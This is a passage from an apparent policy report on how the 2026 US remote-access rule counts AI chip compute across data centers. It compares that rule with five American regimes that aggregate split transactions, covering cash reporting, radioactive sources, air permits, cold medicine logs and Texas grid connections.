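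Even if they do, the operators would have trouble complying. Each one sees only its own 700 chips and may not know that the other four sites exist. Because the remote access rule depends on knowledge, it cannot easily cover a total that none of the suppliers knows. It leaves the multi-vendor problem largely unsolved when one customer uses unrelated sites.

How much this matters depends on what the computers are used for. Training one large model across five sites needs fast links between them, which an operator would probably notice and which would bring the sites closer to meeting the definition. But a company could answer users' questions from many small, unconnected sites and stay below the limit at each.

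### What the exporter has to know

An exporter has "knowledge" of a fact if it is aware of a high probability that the fact is true. BIS can also infer knowledge when a seller deliberately avoids learning the facts. Data centers and chip exporters must investigate their customers, including whether persons in the listed countries directly or indirectly own or control those customers.

The limit applies to the total the data center supplies, so a vendor cannot stay below it by keeping its own order small. For example, if an operator in Norway buys 300 H100s from each of three exporters and plans to rent all 900 to a Chinese company, each order contributes only 4.7 million TPP, but the rental would total 14.2 million.

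1. The first exporter sells 300 chips. If the operator has shown it a plan for all 900, it knows the data center will exceed the limit and needs a license. If it has no reason to expect more than 300, it does not.
2. The second exporter is in the same position. Even with its chips, the data center has only 600.
3. The third exporter needs a license if it knows about the 600 chips already there and the customer they serve. An exporter that asked the operator no questions would be taking a risk.

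An exporter that makes reasonable inquiries could still receive a false answer, but the operator knows the total. BIS says that if a data center starts supplying a significant volume of compute to covered customers after the original export, the owner, the operator or another party making the transfer must obtain a license. In the example, the operator would have to apply before renting more than 757 of its H100s to the Chinese company, even if all three exporters had lawfully sold without a license.

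This arrangement is better than relying on vendors alone, because the seller has to check before the sale and the party with the fullest records remains responsible afterwards. Its main limitation is that the operator may be a foreign company with no office or assets in the United States. BIS can respond by cutting off future chips. It has also said it will watch for countries that tolerate evasion, and that it could restrict imports from them or tighten controls on chips sent to them.

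An operator cannot reduce its total by buying chips already installed in foreign-made servers. US export rules normally exempt some foreign products that contain only a small share of American parts, but Morrison Foerster notes that sellers cannot use this exemption if they know of a prohibited use.

The rule also covers indirect access. An operator might rent 1,000 H100s to a cloud company in another country, which then rents them to a Chinese developer. The rule covers the developer even though it does not cover the cloud company. The operator would need to ask resellers whom they serve, and the resellers may regard their customer lists as confidential.

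### When the use of a chip changes

TPP is a rate and the limit specifies no time period, such as a month or a year, so the total is the computing capacity that covered customers can use at one time. Under a literal reading, 800 H100s rented for a day exceed the limit but 700 rented for a year do not, although the 700 could do about 320 times as much work.

For example, an operator might buy 2,000 H100s to serve a Norwegian bank. If the bank leaves after 18 months and a Chinese company takes over 800 of the chips, that company has access to 12.7 million TPP. The operator now needs a license, even though no chip has moved or changed owner, because US export law treats a change in use within the same country as a transfer. According to Morrison Foerster, the same applies to a company that bought the machines second-hand and had no part in the original export.

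An operator therefore has to update its total whenever a contract begins, grows or is transferred. It also has to repeat its ownership checks. If a Chinese company bought a European start-up that already rented 800 H100s, the start-up would then have a Chinese ultimate parent and would presumably become a covered customer, even if it rented no more chips.

### Services that existed before the rule

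Some data centers were already above the limit when BIS published the rule. To continue serving covered customers, they must obtain a license by February 17, 2027, which is 90 days after November 19, 2026. BIS says those that do not could "face future export restrictions".

This wording is less direct than an order to stop. A data center with all the chips it needs might tolerate a threat to its future supply, at least for a while, but one that buys new chips every year could hardly take the risk. Morrison Foerster also calls some of the rule's statements about the legal status of earlier deployments "significant but contestable", so operators may dispute whether BIS could have acted against them before the rule.

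The 90-day period also shows why an aggregation rule needs to cover existing capacity explicitly. The 2024 proposed rule left it unclear whether owners of existing clusters had to report. With the 90-day period, BIS named those owners and gave them a date. It separately gave qualifying shipments of chips in transit 30 days to arrive.

### Commercial recommender systems

The license requirement does not apply to commercial recommender systems, the software that online stores and social media companies use to choose which products or posts to show. BIS considers them a smaller threat to national security. The exception matters because these systems can run on large numbers of the same chips that developers use for language models.

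It also means that a list of chips and customers is not enough to calculate a total. Suppose a Chinese social media company rents 2,000 H100s, using 1,500 to recommend videos and 500 to develop a chatbot. Without the exempt chips, the company has 7.9 million TPP and the data center is below the limit. Moving 300 chips from recommendations to the chatbot would raise the total to 12.7 million TPP without changing the hardware or the contract.

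Cloud companies may find such a change hard to detect because they usually cannot see their customers' code. They could ask customers to declare what they run and give exempt work its own machines, but a declaration is easy to falsify. Even an honest customer may have trouble deciding which of its chips are exempt, since modern recommender systems can contain large language models. An aggregation rule based on chips alone would have been easier to check, but it would have required licenses for a lot of ordinary commerce.

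### Responses to the rule

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) states that the rule was "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury Department and the National Security Council. *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) quotes an early reaction from a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations: "I have never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS." Authorship matters in practice because BIS will have to answer exporters' questions about how to count, and it may not know what the drafters meant by "an entity".

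China's Commerce Ministry warned of countermeasures if the United States acted unilaterally, according to EconoTimes' *China Warns of Countermeasures Over U.S. Data-Center Chip Rule* (2026). Such countermeasures could affect how compute is counted. For instance, if China forbade its companies to disclose their ownership to foreign data center operators, the operators would have to guess which customers were covered or turn away any that might be.

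The analysis firm SemiAnalysis has tracked $12.58 billion of AI cloud business delayed or cancelled since the rule, as summarized in AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026). This suggests customers and data centers are taking the rule seriously, though the figure includes both cancellations and delays while companies apply for licenses. SemiAnalysis thinks Chinese labs may move training to China and run their finished models overseas, which would take advantage of the rule's gap for small, unconnected sites.

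SemiAnalysis also says that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips have reached China. That would be about a million H100s at the power per chip that Epoch AI estimates for the first phase of Colossus. The SemiAnalysis figure is secondhand and hard to check. If it is roughly right, a large amount of Chinese computing capacity came through channels that a count of rentals at foreign data centers would miss.

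Industry has until January 19, 2027, to comment on the rule, which BIS can still revise. Morrison Foerster names the 12 million TPP threshold and how it is aggregated as key issues for companies to raise. Operators will probably ask for a higher limit and a narrower definition of linked data centers. Even those that oppose the rule would benefit if BIS published a worked example of how to count three covered customers at one site.

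## How other reporting regimes add up split purchases

The 2026 remote access rule does not deal well with a customer that stays just below the limit at each of several unrelated suppliers. Regulators in other fields have dealt with split transactions for decades, and some of their rules have been tested in court and in undercover checks. Five American regimes, for cash, radioactive material, air pollution, cold medicine and electricity, each handle a different part of the problem.

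### Cash: one bank, one business day

Under the Bank Secrecy Act of 1970, American banks must report cash transactions above $10,000 to the Treasury Department. Without an aggregation rule, a customer could avoid the report by depositing $6,000 in the morning and $6,000 in the afternoon.

The current regulation, eCFR's *Aggregation*, requires a bank to treat several cash transactions as one if it knows they are by or for the same person and they total more than $10,000 in a business day. The bank adds up cash paid in and cash taken out separately. The FFIEC's *Assessing Compliance with BSA Regulatory Requirements*, the manual for bank examiners, confirms that the bank must count transactions at all its domestic branches.

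Banks count weekend deposits as received on the next business day. If a customer deposits $6,000 on Saturday and $6,000 on Monday, the total is $12,000 and the bank files a report. It files none if the same deposits come on Monday and Tuesday, because totals don't carry over from one business day to the next. A customer could therefore deposit $10,000 on each of 250 business days, or $2.5 million a year, without exceeding the limit. A one-day period would be useless for clusters, because chips stay in use for years and no owner needs to receive 100,000 of them in a day.

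The bank's duty also depends on what it knows. In *Currency Transaction Reporting* (2001), the Treasury's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN) considered two banks under one holding company, where Bank B accepted cash for accounts at Bank A. FinCEN decided that Bank A had to add up a customer's deposits at Bank B only if its own staff, or a computer or manual system it already had, could connect them. It did not require Bank A to build such a system. Since banks under one holding company don't have to search for each other's transactions, unrelated banks certainly don't have to either. If a customer deposits $8,000 at each of three unrelated banks in one day, none of them has to report the $24,000 total.

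The same ruling deals with double counting. Both banks technically had to report a single $12,000 deposit, but FinCEN accepted one report as long as the other bank actually knew that its sister bank had filed. A government could likewise let either the owner or the operator of a cluster report it, as long as the other knows the report was filed.

FinCEN's *Currency Transaction Report Aggregation for Businesses with Common Ownership* (2012) tells banks to presume that separately incorporated businesses are independent even if they have a common owner, which is the opposite of the assumption in the affiliate clause described earlier. A bank can drop the presumption if, for example, the businesses share staff and an address, or one repeatedly pays the other's expenses. In FinCEN's example, Company A deposits $6,000 and Company B deposits $5,000 on the same day. The bank knows that the companies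 share an owner and an address and constantly mix their funds, so it adds the deposits together and reports $11,000.

That presumption makes sense for a bank, which sees only part of its customers' affairs. It would work poorly for a parent company reporting its own clusters, because the parent knows how its subsidiaries operate and would benefit from calling them independent. A compute rule could instead combine affiliates' compute unless the parent shows that they run their machines separately.

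The $10,000 figure dates from the 1970s and does not rise with inflation, so banks report ever smaller transactions in real terms. A Senate bill would raise it to $30,000 and adjust it every five years, according to ABA Banking Journal's *Senators propose raising BSA reporting thresholds* (2025). The Treasury is also weighing higher thresholds and may consider how long a bank has known its customer, according to PYMNTS's *Treasury Rethinks AML Rules for Banks That Know Their Customers* (2026). A fixed threshold in OP/s also covers ever smaller clusters, and the change is faster because each new generation of chips reaches the threshold with fewer machines.

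### The separate offense of splitting

To deal with customers who use several banks, Congress made it a crime, called structuring, to split transactions to avoid a report. The U.S. Code's *Structuring transactions to evade reporting requirement prohibited* applies to transactions with "one or more" banks, so three deposits of $8,000 at three banks can be a crime even though no bank had to file a report. The maximum sentence is five years in prison, or ten if the structuring accompanies another crime or is part of a pattern of illegal activity involving more than $100,000 in 12 months.

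The U.S. Supreme Court's *Ratzlaf v. United States* (1994) concerned what prosecutors have to prove about the customer's state of mind. Waldemar Ratzlaf brought $100,000 in cash to a Nevada casino where he owed $160,000 from playing blackjack. The casino explained that it had to report cash payments above $10,000 but could accept a cashier's check. It lent him a limousine and an employee to take him to nearby banks, and he bought checks for less than $10,000 each, all from different banks.

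Ratzlaf admitted splitting the cash to avoid the banks' reports but argued that the government also had to prove he knew this was illegal. The Court agreed, five to four. The penalty applied only to someone "willfully violating" the law. The offense already required a purpose of avoiding the report, so the majority thought "willfully" had to mean something more. It also doubted that structuring was obviously wrong, and gave the example of a shopkeeper who takes $9,500 to the bank twice a week, instead of a larger sum once, to reduce the risk of a tax audit.

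Prosecutors had to drop many pending cases because investigators had not collected evidence of what defendants knew about the law, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Structuring*. People already convicted challenged their convictions in court. Congress removed the willfulness requirement that September, eight months after the decision. Prosecutors now have to prove only that the defendant split the transactions to evade the report. The shopkeeper in the Court's example would be guilty, but a shopkeeper who deposits $9,500 twice a week because that is what the shop takes in would not be.

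An offense of this kind could suit computing hardware, because a company that buys tens of thousands of chips produces many documents. If the company with 110,000 H100s used three vendors because none had enough stock, its emails would probably show that. They might also show that it had asked each vendor how much it could order before the vendor had to report the sale.

Whether a government needs the offense depends on who has to report. If the customer must report its own total, as under the 2024 proposed rule, buying from three vendors does not change that total, and a customer over the threshold that does not report is already breaking the rule. The offense is more useful when vendors report, because a customer can then keep each order below the vendors' reporting limit without lying to anyone.

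A purpose test would be awkward to apply to the definition of a cluster. If the company with three halls left out the cable to hall C to avoid reporting, the test could make that a crime, even though the halls are less capable when separate. A government that objects to companies avoiding reporting this way would do better to count unconnected halls toward the threshold than to prosecute owners for their motives.

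The offense also produces no report. Investigators have to suspect a customer first, and banks help by filing separate reports on suspicious activity, some on transactions as small as $5,000. Vendors would need a similar way to report suspiciously sized orders.

### Radioactive sources: a shared barrier and a sum of fractions

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) wants to keep thieves from collecting enough radioactive material from hospitals, factories and laboratories to make a dirty bomb, which spreads the material with ordinary explosives. It ranks quantities of material from category 1, the most dangerous, to category 5. NRC's *Scope* applies most of the security rules in Part 37 of the agency's regulations to anyone with "an aggregated category 1 or category 2 quantity" at any site.

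NRC's *10 CFR Part 37* treats material as aggregated if someone could reach it all by breaching a single physical barrier and the total is at least a category 2 quantity. The wording was the same in February 2026, according to CustomsMobile, a website that republishes regulations. In guidance on an earlier version of the test, NCDHHS, North Carolina's health department, gave a locked door at the entrance to a storage room as an example of such a barrier.

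Counting radioactive sources together when they sit behind the same barrier suits the risk of theft, since a thief who gets through the door can take everything behind it. The same rule would give odd results for computers, because two locked halls with 60,000 and 50,000 H100s would count separately even with a fast cable between them. The network test does roughly the same job for clusters, deciding which machines count together. Under either test, owners can change their total by altering the facility, but a second locked door makes theft harder for as long as it stands, while an owner who has unplugged a cable can plug it back in within minutes.

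The NRC's way of adding up unlike materials transfers better. Radioactivity is measured in becquerels, or decays per second, but a becquerel of one material can be far more dangerous than a becquerel of another. NRC's *Appendix A to Part 37* therefore gives each of 16 materials its own limit. For category 2, the limit is 0.3 trillion becquerels of cobalt-60, 1 trillion of cesium-137 and 400 trillion of promethium-147. The licensee adds up the activity of each material, divides it by that material's limit and sums the results:

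R₁/AR₁ + R₂/AR₂ + … + Rₙ/ARₙ

R is the total activity of a material and AR is its limit. The security rules apply if the values of R/AR for all the materials add up to 1 or more. A room with half the limit of cobalt-60 and 60 percent of the limit of cesium-137 has a sum of 1.1, so the rules cover it even though neither material reaches its limit alone.

For chips, R would be the number of each type that an owner holds, and AR the number of that type that would reach the threshold on its own. The table applies the formula to 50,000 H100s and 10,000 Rubins, with AR calculated first from 16-bit speed and then from TPP.

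| Chip | Number held | Limit at 16 bits | Fraction | Limit by TPP | Fraction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 50,000 | 101,000 | 0.495 | 101,000 | 0.495 |
| Rubin | 10,000 | 25,000 | 0.400 | 11,430 | 0.875 |
| Sum | | | 0.895 | | 1.370 |

The owner is about 10 percent below the threshold on the first set of limits and 37 percent above it on the second, so the formula does not determine which unit is right. When every limit comes from the same rated speed, the formula gives the same answer as adding up that speed.

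Its advantage is that the limits don't have to come from a data sheet. Like the weights in BIS's 2006 formula, they could reflect tested performance, so a chip that does better on real training jobs than its rated speed suggests would have a lower limit. Owners would still only need to list their chips and do some division.

A list of chips would need more upkeep than the NRC's table, because chip designers release new models every year, while physicists rarely discover a new material worth adding. A chip not yet on the list would not count at all, which would be a serious gap when the newest and fastest chips came out. A default limit based on TPP would fill that gap until officials had tested the chip.

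### What happened when investigators bought from several vendors

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates federal agencies for Congress, has tested whether a buyer could accumulate a dangerous quantity of radioactive material from smaller purchases. The weak point is category 3, the quantities just below those that Part 37 covers.

GAO's *Nuclear Security* (2016) describes a test of whether the NRC and the states that share its licensing work would approve only legitimate buyers. They refused two of GAO's three applications. GAO obtained a license with the third and got sellers to commit to supplying several category 3 quantities that together reached category 2. The NRC responded by training officials and, in 2019, by issuing guidance that requires an in-person visit to every unknown applicant.

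GAO's *Preventing a Dirty Bomb* (2022) describes a test of sellers' license checks in which investigators bought category 3 quantities of radioactive material from two vendors. GAO concluded that a buyer might reach category 2 by combining such purchases. GAO refused delivery, so the material went back to the sellers. The NRC said that a third order failed and that the public was never in danger. It reminded sellers of their duty to check licenses and agreed with GAO that they should verify category 3 licenses with the regulator.

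The NRC has not made them do so. A draft rule failed in March 2024 when the commissioners split two to two, and GAO found no further action by March 2026. The national tracking system for sources still leaves out category 3, and GAO reports that the NRC has no plans to add it. According to the NRC's website, GAO also asked in 2019 for more security wherever category 3 sources at one facility add up to a higher category. The NRC's *Modernizing Requirements Relating to Physical Protection of Category 1 and Category 2* (2026) describes changes that would mostly loosen Part 37, for instance by ending weekly checks that category 2 material is still there. The changes do not include a new way of aggregating that material.

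These tests are the best evidence from the five regimes on buying from more than one vendor, and they support a low reporting limit for each sale. A buyer of radioactive material needs a license that caps how much it may hold, a stricter requirement than any chip buyer faces. Even so, the cap failed to stop purchases that no one added up. Chip vendors that relied on a customer's signed statement of its total would need a way to check the statement with the government before delivery.

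The comparison with radioactive sources is too pessimistic in one respect, because a large cluster is much harder to hide. A government that missed the sales could still notice the cluster.

### Air pollution: what makes two expansions one project

Under the Clean Air Act, a company needs a demanding permit before it builds a major new source of pollution. For most industries, in places that meet federal air standards, "major" means 250 tons a year of a regulated pollutant. A plant may have dozens of boilers and generators that each emit far less. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) adds their emissions together if they belong to the same industrial group, stand on adjoining or adjacent land and are under common control.

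Suppose a data center company installs backup generators at two neighboring buildings, and each set could emit 150 tons of nitrogen oxides a year. Together they could emit 300 tons, which exceeds the 250-ton threshold and makes the site a major source. If an unrelated company controlled the second building's generators, neither company would reach the threshold. In a 2018 letter, EPA interpreted control as the power to dictate decisions that affect compliance with air pollution rules. Assigning leased chips to the company that decides what work they do follows the same principle.

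Permit officials start with what equipment could emit at full capacity, much as the 2024 proposed rule used a cluster's theoretical maximum speed. But a plant can stay below the threshold by accepting an enforceable limit on its operating hours. A similar limit would be less useful for a cluster, which could run at half capacity for most of the year and still use full capacity for one important training run.

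EPA has also changed how it treats distance. When deciding whether two sites were adjacent, it used to consider whether they depended on each other. In 2012 a federal appeals court rejected that approach in a case about gas wells spread over some 43 square miles, and in 2019 EPA advised permit officials in most industries to consider only physical proximity. BIS moved in the opposite direction with its test for linked data centers. Both choices are reasonable, because pollution affects the air around a site, while computing work can move between sites by cable.

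The harder dispute is about expansions. Once a plant is a major source, adding 40 tons of nitrogen oxides a year can require a new permit. A company that plans to add 50 tons could apply for 25 now and 25 next year. EPA adds the two together if they are really one project, so whether the company needs that permit may depend on what makes them related.

EPA once decided whether to combine a plant's expansions by considering whether they were close in time, shared funding or served the plant's basic purpose. Companies complained that almost everything at a plant serves its basic purpose, so they could not predict which projects EPA would combine. In January 2009 EPA adopted a narrower test, under which projects count together only if they are "substantially related", technically or economically. Being close in time is not enough, and EPA presumes that projects three or more years apart are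 separate. Critics objected that companies could now split their expansions more easily. EPA put the test on hold and proposed in 2010 to withdraw it, but decided in 2018 to keep it.

Both sides have a point about data centers. A second building that uses the first one's substation and joins its network is clearly part of the same project, but a building for another tenant, with its own power supply, may share only a landlord with its neighbor. The companies' complaint would apply to a computing rule based on "basic purpose", because every hall on a campus exists to provide computing.

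A three-year presumption would be far too generous to cluster owners. Epoch AI finds that the capacity of the largest data center doubles every seven months, which amounts to about 35-fold growth in three years. Whether purchases are related matters only if a rule judges each addition by itself, which a stock test does not.

### Cold medicine: a shared log that can stop a sale

Pseudoephedrine is a decongestant that can also be used to make methamphetamine. Since 2006, federal law has limited retail customers to 3.6 grams a day and 9 grams in 30 days. Stores keep the medicine behind the counter or in a locked cabinet, check the buyer's identification and record the sale in a logbook.

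The daily limit caps how much a store may sell a customer across all transactions that day, while the 30-day limit caps how much the customer may buy from all stores combined. A customer who buys 3.6 grams on each of two days has only 1.8 grams left for the rest of the 30 days. If pharmacies kept separate logbooks, a different pharmacy would not know about those purchases.

Most states have therefore connected their pharmacies to a shared electronic log. It works in four steps:

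1. The pharmacist enters the customer's identification and the amount requested.
2. The log adds the amount to the customer's recent purchases at every connected pharmacy.
3. If the total is above a limit, the log advises the pharmacist to refuse the sale.
4. If the sale goes ahead, the log records it and includes it in the next check.

Of the five regimes, this is the only one that totals a customer's purchases across competing sellers before a sale goes through. For chips, the third vendor would enter an order for 30,000 H100s, and the log would add the 80,000 already on record. The vendor could be shown only that the customer had crossed the threshold, not who sold the other chips. Since the aim is a report, the log could send the government a notice without blocking the sale.

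The evidence on whether the system reduced drug production is mixed. Police found far fewer methamphetamine labs in the first years after states and then Congress restricted sales. The number rose again from about 2008, as producers switched to a simpler method that needed less pseudoephedrine and recruited groups of people to buy it for them. Electronic logs blocked many sales during those years, but the number of labs did not consistently fall in the states that used them. Each recruit could stay within the personal limit, so a log that correctly enforced that limit did not detect the group's total.

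Oregon in 2006 and Mississippi in 2010 went further and required a prescription for pseudoephedrine, and both saw large declines in methamphetamine labs. Some of Oregon's neighbors saw similar declines without the requirement, so it is hard to know how much it contributed. Both states dropped it in 2022. The later fall in American labs is even harder to attribute, because cheap methamphetamine from Mexico was replacing local production.

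Recruiting people to buy on someone else's behalf would be harder for chips than for cold medicine, because a box of cold medicine costs a few dollars, while an order for 10,000 H100s costs hundreds of millions and attracts the vendor's attention. But a company can set up a subsidiary more easily than a person can get a second identity, so a chip log would have to record each buyer's ultimate parent company.

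A chip log would also have to keep every purchase on record until the owner sold or scrapped the chips, because it would need to track how many the owner still has. A medicine log can reasonably drop a purchase after 30 days because patients use up their medicine.

### Electric load: one site in Texas

Texas passed Senate Bill 6 in 2025 to control how large electricity users connect to its main grid. According to Compute Law Blog's *Texas ERCOT market and large-load connections for AI data centers*, section 37.0561 of the state's utility code covers customers who request a new or expanded connection where the total load at a single site is above 75 megawatts, though the state's utility commission may choose a lower figure. The grid operator, ERCOT, combines the peak demand of all facilities at the site, even if they have several connection points. Three 30-megawatt buildings on one campus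 would therefore exceed the threshold even if each had its own meter.

At the power per chip that Epoch AI estimates for the first phase of Colossus, 75 megawatts would run about 54,000 H100s. With the GB300s at Colossus 2, the same power would provide roughly 86,000 H100-equivalents. Both figures exclude cooling and are still below the 101,000 needed to reach 10^20 OP/s, so a single site on the grid would normally cross the Texas threshold first. That may change, because chips only about 17 percent more efficient than those GB300s could reach 10^20 OP/s on less than 75 megawatts.

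A large cluster could more easily fall outside the Texas rule if it were split between two sites. Suppose a company has two data centers in different towns, each with a 70-megawatt connection and 60 megawatts left for computing after cooling. With GB300s, each would provide about 69,000 H100-equivalents. A fast private link would make them one cluster of 138,000 under the network test, 37 percent above the American threshold, but neither site would count as a large load in Texas.

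The rule would also miss a site that generates all its own electricity and never requests a connection. Compute Law Blog reports that developers plan about 40 gigawatts of gas power in Texas to supply AI data centers directly. An owner with an existing connection could also replace old chips with faster ones without needing more power. A developer that rents capacity at four sites would not appear as a large customer at any of them, because the duty falls on whoever requests the connection.

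Texas also has a problem with multiple vendors, but there the risk is counting the same project more than once. A developer may ask several utilities to supply one project and go ahead with whichever can connect it first. If three utilities each receive a request for the same 500 megawatts, planners may prepare for 1,500. According to Idaho National Laboratory's *Power System Implications of Operating Large Loads* (2025), customers must now disclose whether they have applied to other Texas utilities. Requests waiting for a connection still grew from 63 gigawatts in December 2024 to 410 in March 2026, and many will never become data centers.

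The same duplication could affect reports of planned clusters. A company short of chips might order 40,000 from each of two vendors and intend to cancel one order, so an official who added up the vendors' orders would count 80,000. Asking the customer to name its overlapping orders, as Texas does, is an easy way to correct this. But the Texas disclosure covers only Texas. Idaho National Laboratory describes other state rules that apply above 100 megawatts in Georgia, above 50 in Utah and above 25 for one Ohio utility, and no one combines a company's sites across these states.

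Texas also has a lower threshold. Since March 2026, a separate rule for forecasting demand has applied to loads of 10 megawatts or more, while the full connection process starts at 75 megawatts. A compute reporting regime could similarly collect a chip count from smaller sites and reserve the longer questions for owners whose sites add up to a large total.

### The five regimes compared

| Regime | What is added | Period | Who adds | Known gap |
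|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cash | One person's cash in, or cash out, at all of a bank's US branches | One business day | The bank | Deposits at unrelated banks |
| Radioactive sources | Fractions of each material's limit behind one barrier | No period; counts what is held | The licensee | Category 3 purchases from several vendors |
| Air pollution | Emissions from nearby equipment in one industry under common control, and from related expansions | Tons per year; expansions three years apart presumed separate | The plant's owner, with review by permit officials | One expansion presented as several |
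| Cold medicine | One buyer's purchases at all connected pharmacies | One day and 30 days | The shared log | Several people buying for one producer |
| Texas electric load | Peak demand of all facilities at one site | No period; counts peak demand | The customer, utility and grid operator | Linked sites below 75 MW, and sites with their own power |
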